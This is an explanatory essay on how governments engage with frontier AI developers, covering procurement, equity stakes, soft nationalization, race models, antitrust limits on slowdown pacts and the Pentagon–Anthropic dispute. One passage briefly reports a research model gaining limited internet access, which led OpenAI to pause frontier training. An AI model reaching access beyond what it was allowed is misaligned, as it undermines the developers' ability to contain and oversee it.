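# State Involvement in AI Developers, from Customer to Owner

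## The ways a state can be involved in an AI developer

A frontier AI developer is a company or public body that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Examples include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and China's DeepSeek, all started by private founders. Governments have since become customers and overseers of such companies and, in some countries, their funders. US officials have also talked about the government becoming a shareholder.

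The way a government gets involved matters mainly because it affects how quickly and carefully developers work. Much of the present pace comes from a commercial race, in which a company that falls behind loses revenue, staff and market share. In a race between states, governments set or force the pace because each fears that another will get ahead. In either kind of race, the people in charge may take shortcuts that raise both their chance of finishing first and the chance of a disaster. Whether government involvement makes this worse depends largely on what the government does, such as whether it only buys software or also decides what gets built.

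### What a developer needs

A trained model is a file of numbers, called model weights, that anyone with a copy can run. Producing that file takes specialized chips running in large data centers for weeks or months, and serving the model to customers takes more chips. The industry calls these resources compute.

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus a US company files before selling shares to the public, gives an unusually full account of the cost. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, reported from it that the company spent $5.6 billion on compute in the second quarter of 2026, against revenue of $11.6 billion, and had committed to at least $542 billion of future spending on compute and infrastructure. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, included chip leases and reached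 a total of up to $750 billion. In the first half of the year, computing for research and future models cost $9.7 billion, about four times the cost of serving customers.

Private investors have so far supplied the capital. According to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still held $131 billion of it. A government that hopes to gain influence over such a company by offering money is therefore competing with many other funders. A public grant would bring much more influence in a country without investors on that scale.

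Chips and power give officials more leverage, because governments license the export of advanced chips and issue the permits for data centers, power stations and grid connections. According to the investment site inter.capital, Anthropic gets its computing mainly from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which also compete with it, and two of its supply deals call for up to 5 gigawatts of capacity from Amazon and about 3.5 from Google and Broadcom. A large nuclear reactor produces about one gigawatt.

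Skilled staff are harder for a state to supply. It can grant or refuse visas and security clearances, and it can forbid people from working for a rival country, but it cannot easily replace researchers who resign.

A government can also affect a developer's revenue by becoming a customer, or by taking customers away when it forbids sales abroad or tells its own contractors to drop a product. About 80 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay by use. Kahn notes that many of them can cut back or leave with little or no notice, while much of the compute bill falls due regardless. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, published in June 2026, lists what American developers want from Washington: chips, power, permits, procurement and access to foreign markets, but not capital.

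### Eight forms of involvement

Procurement is the purchase of models, computing or services by contract. For example, US agencies use Anthropic's Claude models on classified networks. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) argues that in national-security work the state is never just another buyer, partly because its authority over the supply chain also covers contractors who build on a developer's models.

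A subsidy is money or computing that the state provides without expecting repayment. India subsidizes domestic developers with public funds and computing time through its IndiaAI Mission. *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?* (Kalash, 2026) cites reports that the government may take a small stake in one of them, Sarvam AI, in return.

With a loan guarantee, the state promises to repay the lenders if the borrower cannot, so the borrower can raise money more cheaply. The guarantee costs the state nothing at first. In 1979, the US Congress rescued the carmaker Chrysler with a law that authorized up to $1.5 billion in guarantees and set up a board of senior officials to supervise the company's plans.

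An equity stake is ownership of part of a company, with or without voting rights. The US government agreed in August 2025 to take about 10 percent of the chipmaker Intel in place of grants it had promised. *Wind of Change* (2026) describes this as a passive holding with no seat on the board. A golden share is a small holding that carries special rights, such as a veto or a board seat. The Trump administration took one in U.S. Steel when it approved the company's sale to Nippon Steel, and has since acquired direct stakes in more than a dozen companies, according to the American Action Forum, a Washington policy institute.

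A security mandate is a binding rule on how a developer protects its models, premises and staff from theft or sabotage. A modest example is a standard clause in US defense contracts that requires the contractor to meet standards for guarding sensitive information and to report a computer intrusion within 72 hours.

Release control is a government's formal or informal power over when a model is released and who may use it. Fortune (2026) reported that in June 2026 the US government restricted access to Anthropic's Fable 5 model soon after its release, following a warning from Amazon.

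In directed research, a company or laboratory does the work and the state sets its goals, limits or priorities. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) describes a case in which the state set a limit. Developers had told the National Security Agency (NSA), the US code-breaking service, that their models were advancing unexpectedly fast on mathematics that could help defeat encryption, and the administration asked them to pause that work. It is unclear whether all of them did.

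Nationalization transfers ownership of a developer, or full control over its operations, to the state. The United States has not nationalized any frontier developer, but it did nationalize the railroads by taking control of their operations. The federal government ran them from the end of 1917 until 1920, while the shareholders kept their shares and received compensation.

### Ownership and control

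These forms of involvement differ in how much of a developer the state owns and in how much control it has over the developer's decisions. Because the two can vary separately, the forms cannot be ranked on a single scale from a contract, the lightest, to a seizure, the heaviest.

Ownership and control can be separate even when no government is involved. When Anthropic filed to go public, it planned to issue a single share, with 50.1 percent of the votes on general matters and no claim on profits, to a company run by its seven founders. A trust whose members have no financial interest in the company elects most of the directors. The big strategic partners mostly hold shares without votes. Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement leaves the founders in charge more or less indefinitely, since together with the employees they can overrule the trust. A government that bought a tenth of the ordinary voting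 shares would have about 5 percent of the general vote, and no vote on the directors whom the trust elects.

A government can restrict an AI developer's products without owning shares in the company. In June 2026, eWeek's *Washington Wants a Piece of the AI Boom* covered talks about public stakes in AI companies. Officials had not decided anything about ownership, but they had already forced Anthropic to restrict Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the more closely held model on which Fable is based.

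Proposals for public ownership differ just as widely in the control they would bring. *Scaling Sovereign Wealth* (Wu, 2026) separates mechanisms that share AI's profits from mechanisms that strengthen public oversight. A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders aims to do both. It would claim 50 percent of every "systemically important" AI company, with full voting rights and board seats, according to *Wind of Change*. Kalash instead proposes a small stake, held in a ring-fenced fund, with its votes capped or suspended.

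The table places the eight forms by both measures. Some appear twice, because the terms of a deal can matter more than its type.

| State's share of ownership | Little say over decisions | A say over particular decisions | A say over most decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Subsidy or loan guarantee with few conditions | Procurement; security mandate; release control; directed research; loan guarantee with a supervising board (Chrysler) | Nationalization of operations alone (US railroads, 1917–1920) |
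| A minority | Passive equity stake (Intel) | Golden share (U.S. Steel) | |
| Half or more | | | Equity stake with full votes and board seats (the Sanders bill); nationalization of ownership |

Owning part of a company does not reliably give a government more control over it, and some critics think it can do the opposite. *Bernie Sanders' AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good* (2026) points to Norway's sovereign wealth fund, which holds large stakes in oil companies. Those stakes do not seem to have made the companies greener, and the essay argues that Norway's dependence on them has held back its own climate policy. The LPE Project, which publishes work on law and political economy, similarly argues that the US government's stake in Intel entrenches the company and weakens the state's ability to direct development. These arguments come from other industries, and they apply most easily to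 a passive fund. Still, they give a reason to doubt that a state that owns shares in an AI developer is partway to directing it.

A state can also gain extensive control over AI developers without owning any part of them. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) considers a government that monopolizes the computing power needed to train frontier models. Only the state's project could then train a leading model, and the result would resemble nationalization even though every company kept its owners.

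The state does not have all the control either. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) argues that no single party controls frontier AI, and that developers, chip and cloud suppliers, public buyers and large investors each have a form of control that the others lack. The Fable 5 case fits this argument. Amazon has invested about $8 billion in Anthropic, but it influenced the release by taking a finding to the White House.

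### Soft nationalization

In 2024, the researchers Cheng and Katzke expected the US government to gain control over AI developers gradually, by combining many policy tools as national-security worries grew, and to turn to full public ownership only as a last resort. They called this process soft nationalization. At the time, most people discussing a takeover instead imagined a second Manhattan Project (the wartime program that built the atomic bomb).

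The list has thirteen sets of levers in four groups. The first group covers management and includes inspections, resident government liaisons, board seats, approval of executives and joint projects. The second limits operations, meaning what a developer may train, whom it may sell to, what customers may do with the model and how much compute it may use. The third covers security and containment, from clearances for researchers to the classification of their findings. The fourth is financial and ranges from minority stakes and golden shares to profit caps and complete buyouts. Within each set, the levers run from mild to severe. With customers, for instance, the government might first ask for a list of the major ones, then require its approval for large contracts, and finally become the only distributor. A government can use severe levers in one set and mild ones in another.

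Cheng and Katzke gave several reasons for thinking an outright takeover unlikely. American policymakers tend to credit private competition for the country's lead in AI and would fear losing that lead. There are also large practical obstacles. The parent companies of several developers were each worth more than $1 trillion, and Nvidia, which makes most of the chips, was worth about $3 trillion. The research teams were also closely integrated with the rest of their parents' businesses. Shareholders would fight a takeover in court and in Congress. Most importantly, the government could get most of what it wants for national security more cheaply with the milder levers.

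The name is one weakness. A reader objected early on that ordinary contracts and monitoring are not nationalization of any kind, and the two researchers largely agreed. If every contract counts as nationalization, the prediction is almost certain to come true.

The account's central point has held up. Washington has not taken over any developer, but it has turned to one means of influence after another. In February 2026 the Pentagon, now called the Department of War, threatened to use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president prioritize contracts and finance production for national defense. According to *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, the department wanted to change Anthropic's terms of service, and the dispute ended with it designating the company a supply-chain risk. In October Trump chose the director of national intelligence to lead a new federal AI task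 force, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). By December, VandeHei writes, the NSA was examining unreleased models more closely than the public knew, and the administration had "rejected or pulled back several models."

State control over AI developers has grown in some places and shrunk in others, rather than growing steadily. A 2023 executive order required developers to share safety-test results with the government. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* calls it the only binding federal rule aimed specifically at frontier AI. The Trump administration revoked it in 2025. On September 29, 2026, company leaders and Trump signed a "morally binding" commitment. According to *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* (Görgen, 2026), it leaves audits to the companies' own boards and gives no public authority the power to receive reports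 or impose penalties.

Cheng and Katzke also assumed that Washington would not slow frontier research without an agreement that included China, except perhaps where the risk was high and the advantage small. The request to pause work on encryption counts against this assumption, because code-breaking has obvious value to an intelligence service and officials wanted the pause partly because they feared China would steal the results.

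### The Cairo Review's three stages

Cheng and Katzke offered a set of options, while The Cairo Review proposed a sequence for the United States. In the first stage, visibility, developers report on their models, large computing clusters and incidents, submit to evaluations and meet security requirements. In the second, conditional permission, the government gains access to training runs, holds back certain releases, restricts who may use a model and has a say over dangerous cyber or biological capabilities. In the last, operational integration, developers run classified projects, come to depend on defense and intelligence contracts, and get priority for chips and power while officials direct part of their capacity. Formal nationalization becomes a serious option only if these measures fail to satisfy the government, or after a crisis.

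The article lists four developments that could push the US government toward integration or past it: a model that crosses a widely recognized danger threshold, a major training run that officials learn about too late, military dependence on frontier models, and a shock from abroad such as a Chinese breakthrough. It predicts that China will take a different route, since the Chinese government can already steer its developers without seizing them.

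The sequence is a useful way to sort the state's powers, but it already fits poorly as a timetable, partly on the article's own evidence. Anthropic had engineers working inside the NSA, which looks like integration, while visibility was still mostly voluntary. Trump's executive order of that spring set up a 30-day window for the government to examine new models before release, but developers could choose whether to take part, and the order did not require a license. The restriction on Fable 5 then put conditional permission into practice without a settled procedure. The Cairo Review recognizes this improvisation and concludes that the contest has moved from ownership to the authority to decide whether a model is safe enough to release.

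## What would turn a commercial race into an interstate one

A government can gain the power to hold back a model while companies still set the pace of competition. It can also start a contest between countries by announcing that it must beat a rival, even if it owns and controls nothing. Four questions help distinguish these situations: who decides the pace, what happens to that decision-maker if it loses, who bears the harm from a disaster, and whether a foreign government responds.

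### The four tests

The pace of AI development depends on a few recurring decisions, such as when to start a training run, how long to test a model and when to release it. An agency that buys a finished model makes none of these decisions, but one that sets a delivery date or forbids a pause makes at least one, and so helps set the pace. Officials and companies can also share the decisions, as when the Trump administration asked developers to pause their work on encryption but left the rest of their research alone.

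The worse it would be to lose a race, the more danger a company or government will accept to avoid losing. A company that comes second in AI can still have a large business, but a government may believe that a hostile state with a lead in AI could break its codes, disable its weapons and dictate terms to it, making second place worthless. That belief drives the government's decision even if it is wrong. The rival's identity also matters, since Washington would lose much less if a British developer got ahead than if a Chinese one did.

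Some of the harm from a disaster falls on people who had no say in the decision that led to it. A company's shareholders can lose only what they invested, and a court cannot make a bankrupt company pay for all the damage it caused. A government answers for a whole population, so it may count more of the harm. But it may count less than it should if the victims live abroad or if officials can keep the failure secret. Executives also have a personal reason to avoid a global disaster, since they would have to live through it too.

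An interstate race requires a foreign government to respond. If Washington invests heavily in AI and no other government reacts, American companies still compete mostly with each other. Once another state speeds up its own program, restricts exports or steals model weights, each side can cite the other's behavior as a reason to hurry. The risks also go beyond AI accidents. The EA Forum's encyclopedia-style entry *ai race* notes that a race between governments could increase global instability and make a war between great powers more likely.

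A race is fully interstate when a government sets the pace, that government dreads losing to another state, and the other state responds. Whether the people in charge accept more danger for more speed is a separate matter, which depends on how bad losing would be for them and how much of the harm from a disaster they would bear. A company with enormous bills, as Anthropic has for compute, might become more reckless if it fell behind, even with no government involved. A government that took charge of a race against a foreign rival could be more careful than the companies were, because it considered losses that they could ignore.

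### Weighing speed against danger

A simple calculation shows how these pressures combine. Suppose that a decider has a chance q of winning and a chance p of causing a disaster. It values winning at V, losing at L and a disaster at D. Its expected value is then:

(1 − p)(qV + (1 − q)L) + pD

The expression qV + (1 − q)L is the average value of the race if no disaster happens. The decider multiplies it by the chance of avoiding a disaster, 1 − p, and then adds the value of a disaster multiplied by its probability, p.

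In this illustration, winning is worth 100 to the decision-maker. A careful path gives a 50 percent chance of winning and a 5 percent chance of causing a disaster. A shortcut raises those chances to 60 and 10 percent. Nobody has measured the real numbers.

| Decider | L | D | Careful path | Shortcut | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company for which second place is still valuable | 60 | 0 | 76 | 75.6 | Care |
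| State that fears losing to an enemy and ignores public harm | 0 | 0 | 47.5 | 54 | Shortcut |
| State that fears losing and counts public harm | 0 | −200 | 37.5 | 34 | Care |
| State that considers defeat a catastrophe too | −50 | −200 | 13.75 | 16 | Shortcut |

For the company, the careful path gives 0.95 × (50 + 30) = 76 and the shortcut gives 0.90 × (60 + 24) = 75.6, so the careful path is only slightly better. If the company valued second place at less than about 56.5, it would take the shortcut.

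The state in the second row faces the same odds but sees no value in losing, so the shortcut becomes clearly better. If the state also counts the public's losses, the shortcut becomes the worse choice, provided that the state values a disaster at worse than −130. In the last row, a state that regards defeat as a calamity in itself may take the shortcut even though it counts all the harm. Putting a state in charge could therefore push the decision either way, depending on whether the fear of losing grows more than the share of the harm that the decider takes into account.

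The rule leaves out disasters that the rival causes, and these can change the answer. Suppose the state in the third row thinks a victorious rival would have some chance of causing a disaster of the same size. Losing then has a negative value, and the shortcut becomes the better choice once that chance passes about 15 percent. This weakens the hope that public responsibility will make governments cautious. A state that cares about the victims of its own mistakes will also care about the victims of its rival's mistakes, and may hurry to prevent those mistakes.

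### The race as a game

The calculation also treats the chance of winning as fixed, although it depends on what the rival does. Suppose two states both fear losing and ignore public harm. Each prefers the shortcut if the other is careful. But if both take it, their chances return to 50 percent while the danger each creates stays at 10 percent, so each ends up with 45 instead of the 47.5 it would have had if both had been careful.

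*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this problem more generally. Several teams, n in total, compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner then succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Capability mostly decides the race when μ is high, but a team can gain a lot by skimping on safety when μ is low.

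Every team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0 a team does not mind who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad to it as a disaster. The three researchers then looked for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can do better by changing only its own.

In the simplest case, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Suppose a team lowers its safety by a tiny amount, ε.

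- Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of letting a rival win is worth s × e, so it gains εse/μ.
- It would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in those cases it now causes a disaster slightly more often. This costs it ε/n.

The gain and the loss balance when s = μ/(en). The probability of disaster is therefore 1 − μ/(en), or zero if μ is at least en.

Since the risk depends on n multiplied by e, fewer teams and less enmity both make the race safer. This matters for any plan to merge a country's developers, including the proposals for a single national project. With μ = 1, the formula gives five companies with an enmity of 0.4 a 50 percent risk of disaster. If they merged into two teams and enmity stayed at 0.4, the risk would fall to zero. But if the two teams were national projects with an enmity of 1, the risk would be 50 percent again. A merger can even increase the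 risk, which would rise from 33 to 50 percent if three companies with an enmity of 0.5 became two national projects with an enmity of 1.

Armstrong and colleagues favored mergers and listed joint projects among the ways to reduce enmity. That makes sense when a project joins the rivals, but one that joins only one side's developers leaves the rivalry between the sides in place.

"Racing to the Precipice" also finds, surprisingly, that information makes the race more dangerous. With two teams, an enmity of 1 and μ = 2, the risk is zero if no team knows any capability, including its own, 33 percent if each team knows only its own, and 42 percent if every team knows everyone's. When capabilities are public, the leading team is careful if it is far ahead but cuts its precautions if a rival is close behind. When each team knows only its own capability, only the weaker teams gamble, so adding teams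 can lower the risk in races where skill matters a lot. If enmity is low, private information can be more dangerous than public information. Complete ignorance is always the safest case, so in this model a government that tells its developers exactly how close a foreign rival has come could make them less careful.

In this deliberately simple model, all the teams choose at once and none can wait for safer methods. Every team also values a disaster the same way, which matters more for the question of state involvement. The model therefore cannot represent a state that bears more of the harm than a company does, although it can represent one that hates losing more.

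*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models races between states that can deploy a technology before learning how to minimize its risks. The danger depends on whether the laggard uses the technology before it is safe. If the two states are only moderately hostile, or the laggard is not very capable, it holds off unless it catches up with the leader. If they are very hostile and the laggard is not far behind, it cuts corners to gamble for an advantage, and the shared risk then falls if it catches up.

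In the version of *Racing to the Precipice* where capabilities are public, a closer rival always makes the leader less careful, so a comfortable lead makes the race safer. In the later model, by contrast, a modest lead over a bitter enemy can be more dangerous than a tie, because the state that is behind has a reason to gamble and enough skill to make the gamble worthwhile.

The difference matters for American policy toward China. In November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said US frontier companies were rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. If that gap makes China a capable laggard, preserving it while raising hostility could be the worst combination. Neither model of the race can settle this, because neither specifies the gap in months at which a laggard gives up or starts to gamble.

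The two models also lead to different expectations about safety research. *Safety Not Guaranteed* includes risk compensation, in which people use a technology less cautiously when it becomes safer. When states are holding back from the riskiest technologies, making those technologies somewhat safer can tempt them to go ahead, so the overall danger falls by less than expected or even rises. A government that pays for safety research would therefore still have to watch what its own developers and its rivals do with the results.

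### How companies compete, and when they slow down

The commercial race already worries some of the people in it. In July 2026, senior employees of several developers signed a statement that acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development. In September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that commercial incentives can spur a race to the bottom, and called on developers to improve their models more slowly. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed about the incentives and described companies racing for market share and investors' cash with little to restrain them. But he doubted that the industry should police itself, and pointed out that the company calling for a slower pace was winning the race.

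Even so, two of the leading companies slowed some of their work that year. On August 18, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules...* (August 2026). A month later, a research model gained limited access to the internet, and the company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from September 20 to October 1. OpenAI has since cut off frontier training from the live internet, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026).

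Anthropic announced its own delay on November 30. It postponed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reproduces the announcement. Anthropic said it wanted to protect the model weights better and improve alignment, and that no incident had prompted the decision. Amodei called six weeks very substantial in a race where American developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

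The effect on AI progress was probably much smaller than six weeks. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, because Anthropic's other research continued (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). The group thought its model slightly understated the effect. It expected a larger effect from another Anthropic commitment, an experimental 14-day wait before using each new model for AI research. If the company kept that up while progress accelerated, the group estimated that full automation of AI research would arrive about two weeks later than it otherwise would.

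These episodes fit a race in which a company can afford to lose a few weeks if it expects to keep most of its customers, and may gain something in return. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei 2026) describes a "race to the top" in which good safety practices attract staff. Anthropic asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which practice made them choose Anthropic, and Amodei reports that those companies then become much more interested in it. His evidence is his own experience at a company that benefits from this account, but the mechanism is plausible where skilled researchers are scarce and can choose their employer.

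The voluntary pauses were also short, and Amodei considers a complete stop infeasible and undesirable, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first." Fear of a foreign government thus influences a company's decision without any instruction from its own government. The race has not become fully interstate, because the company still decides the pace, but the company now believes that losing would have worse consequences than lost revenue.

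### Agreements to slow down

A company that slows development alone risks falling behind. If the leading companies agreed to slow together, each could keep its place and have more time for safety work. American law makes such an agreement difficult. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the country's main antitrust law, forbids companies from making agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. An agreement to improve products more slowly can harm buyers much as an agreement to raise prices does, because buyers get less for their money.

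Good intentions are a weak defense in antitrust cases. In 1978, a society of professional engineers argued to the Supreme Court that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from cheap and unsafe work. The court rejected the argument, holding that competitors cannot justify a restraint by claiming that competition itself is harmful.

On September 18, 2026, four subscribers to AI chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, under the same section, alleging that the companies agreed to slow the improvement of competing products. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the subscribers want an injunction and triple damages, and that they built their case almost entirely on public statements. The subscribers allege that the companies' leaders made an agreement that was "proposed in public, accepted in public, and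 confirmed in public."

Amodei made the proposal in a September essay, and Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Musk, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all responded favorably the day it appeared. Amodei had written that the government would need to issue a narrow waiver for certain safety conversations, but Altman replied that OpenAI did not think it had to wait for one. According to Stan, OpenAI's policy chief confirmed the next day that joint work with the two rival developers had begun weeks earlier. The plaintiffs treat the request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew the legal risk, and the decision to go ahead without one as evidence of intent.

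The plaintiffs do not claim that the safety concerns are fake. They also accept that a company may slow down by itself, and object only to an agreement to do so, according to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026). Under their theory, Anthropic's six-week delay would be lawful, but a promise by its rivals to match it might not be. The plaintiffs have not yet shown that the favorable replies amounted to an agreement.

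Existing law probably allows some cooperation among developers. Miller, a lawyer at Vinson & Elkins, argued in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that developers have more room for joint safety work than the debate about an antitrust waiver suggests. Sharing a method for testing models is easier to defend than agreeing on when to train the next one. For some government-sponsored agreements, the Defense Production Act also offers a defense against antitrust claims.

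Federal officials and critics of the industry were suspicious of the companies' request for an antitrust exemption. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, one of the two federal antitrust agencies, doubted the sincerity of companies that wanted both more regulation and permission to agree on limits, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. According to the headline of Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, the administration later dismissed the request as "moat-digging," meaning an attempt by the leading companies to keep competitors out. Hanley and Rao (2026) called the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

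The suspicion is reasonable, because the companies that would agree on a slower pace also have a lead to protect. But without the exemption, they have no lawful way to stop the commercial race themselves. The government could instead set one pace for everyone. The "morally binding" commitment of September 29 did not do this. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

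Two governments can legally agree to limit a race, whereas companies that did so could violate the Sherman Act and be sued by their subscribers for triple damages. The United States and the Soviet Union, for example, agreed to limit their missiles in 1972 while remaining enemies. Governments can also bind every developer on their territory, including new ones that took no part in the talks. Turning a commercial race into an interstate one may therefore make the competitors more hostile while giving them a legal way to end the race.

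No court can force a great power to keep a treaty the way it can enforce a lawful contract between companies, so each side must find it worthwhile to comply. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models one such bargain, in which the state that is behind gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in exchange. The bargain can hold without an outside enforcer, but when the rewards for being first are high, it prevents a race only for some sizes of gap between the two states.

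The longer a slowdown has to last, the more a treaty is needed. Lifland argued that making the risks very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead over China, so a slowdown in one country could not be enough. He wanted the United States to pause AI research first, partly to show China that it was serious, and then negotiate. If China seemed determined to race, he wanted the United States to resume as slowly as it could without losing. Amodei rejected a pause but also wanted coordination with China, along with continued limits on chip exports. He welcomed the White House's steps toward a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, though a hotline would do much less than an agreement on the pace of development.

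## Procurement: the state as customer

When a state buys an AI model, the developer keeps the same owners and usually the same research plans. The state can still change how the developer behaves, because it supplies revenue, specifies what it wants and can threaten to exclude the company from future business. In the United States, the threat of exclusion has mattered most so far and the revenue least.

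### How the Pentagon buys a model

A purchase usually starts with a solicitation, in which an agency describes a need and invites offers. The Pentagon described its needs broadly when it signed agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI in the summer of 2025. Its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office announced that the companies would help it develop "agentic AI workflows," in which a model carries out a series of tasks with little supervision (CDAO, 2025). The office called its approach "commercial-first," meaning it would start from products already on the market.

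The contracts were for prototypes and ran for two years, as Bowden (2025) reported in *Pentagon Awards Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI Contracts*. At least two of them, Anthropic's and OpenAI's, were "other transaction" agreements, which Congress exempts from most of the usual purchasing rules. Each of the four had a ceiling of $200 million, but the government did not have to spend that much. When the Pentagon signed with OpenAI in June 2025, it committed about $2 million, or 1 percent of the ceiling.

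The terms of use determine what the customer may do with the model. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California described Anthropic's terms in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), which sets out the undisputed facts of the company's work for the government. The Pentagon got Claude through other companies' platforms, and those companies accepted Anthropic's usage policy. The policy for military work was looser than the commercial one. It allowed analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but it always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon selects and attacks targets without human involvement.

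Before a model can run on sensitive networks, officials have to accredit both the company and the product. Anthropic went through 18 months of vetting to get a Top Secret facility clearance. In June 2025 the Pentagon and the General Services Administration, which buys for much of the civilian government, approved Claude for the most sensitive unclassified work.

Once Anthropic delivers a model to a classified network, it cannot read the Pentagon's prompts, alter the model or shut it down. Anthropic therefore has no technical means of enforcing its usage policy, which binds the Pentagon only by contract. An update requires a completely new model, which the Pentagon and its cloud suppliers test before use.

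The last step is renewal or expansion. A successful prototype can lead to a much larger production contract without a new competition, so a developer has a reason to please the customer during the trial. The customer can also use a renewal or expansion to reopen terms it accepted earlier. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon began this way, when the two sides discussed putting Claude on a new military platform.

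### How much the revenue matters

If the Pentagon spent the full $200 million allowed under Anthropic's contract evenly over two years, it would pay the company $100 million a year. That is about 0.2 percent of Anthropic's annualized sales in the second quarter of 2026, which were about $46 billion. The share would be even smaller for Google, whose parent company took in about $350 billion in 2024. The money could have mattered more to xAI, which had far less revenue when it signed.

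A developer in Anthropic's position can afford to lose such a contract, but losing customers who also work for the government would be harder to absorb. The Pentagon's leverage therefore comes mainly from its influence over what other companies buy. Anthropic told the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California that a full ban would cut its revenue from defense contractors and related clients by 50 to 100 percent, and its total revenue for 2026 by "multiple billions of dollars." Even a loss of $2 billion would be twenty times the most that the Pentagon was likely to pay it in a year.

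Anthropic made that estimate itself while asking a court for help. The government replied that Anthropic's valuation had risen and that the company still had its federal contracts. Lin was unpersuaded because she had suspended the ban in March, so the figures reflected how the company did without it.

The state also depends on its suppliers. When President Trump ordered agencies to drop Anthropic, he gave the Pentagon and other departments six months to phase out its products because they were already using them. A military that builds a model into its systems cannot replace it quickly, which gives the supplier some bargaining power and gives officials a reason to resent the supplier's conditions.

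### The two uses Anthropic refused

In the fall of 2025 the Pentagon wanted to deploy Claude on GenAI.mil, its AI platform. It asked Anthropic to remove every restriction and allow "all lawful uses." Anthropic agreed to drop most restrictions but kept the two on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

Amodei gave different reasons for objecting to Claude's use in autonomous weapons and in surveillance. He said Claude was not reliable enough to run the weapons, given the harm a mistake could cause. That objection could stop applying as models improve. But better models would make the problem he saw with surveillance worse. He argued that AI makes possible things that existing law was not written to address, so a use could be lawful and still be an abuse.

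On January 9, 2026, Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, ordered the department to include an "any lawful use" clause, which it had been disputing with Anthropic, in every contract for AI services. Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on February 24. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable," but said the Pentagon had many other vendors that had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept the clause. If it refused, he said, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions.

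Amodei publicly refused on February 26. The next day, Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon. Amodei reportedly told his staff that the safeguards in that deal were "safety theater."

Hegseth signed the formal designation on March 3. A four-page memo by Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating with Anthropic, provided the whole rationale. Michael described the company as hostile and warned that it could disable Claude or alter its behavior during a military operation. On March 4 he emailed Amodei about the latest draft of the contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

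### What the designation does

A designation allows the Pentagon to refuse a company's products and to stop Pentagon contractors from using that company as a subcontractor on covered work. The Pentagon designated Anthropic under two laws. Section 3252 covers the department's national-security systems, while Section 4713, part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, covers information technology more broadly.

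Neither law supports Hegseth's original announcement. The government conceded that he had no statutory power to bar contractors from all business with Anthropic. In court, its lawyers also narrowed the meaning of the Section 3252 designation, according to the law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*. Under their reading, a contractor could still use Claude in work for commercial customers or other agencies. It could even use it under a general license to write software for a military system, as long as Anthropic was not a formal subcontractor.

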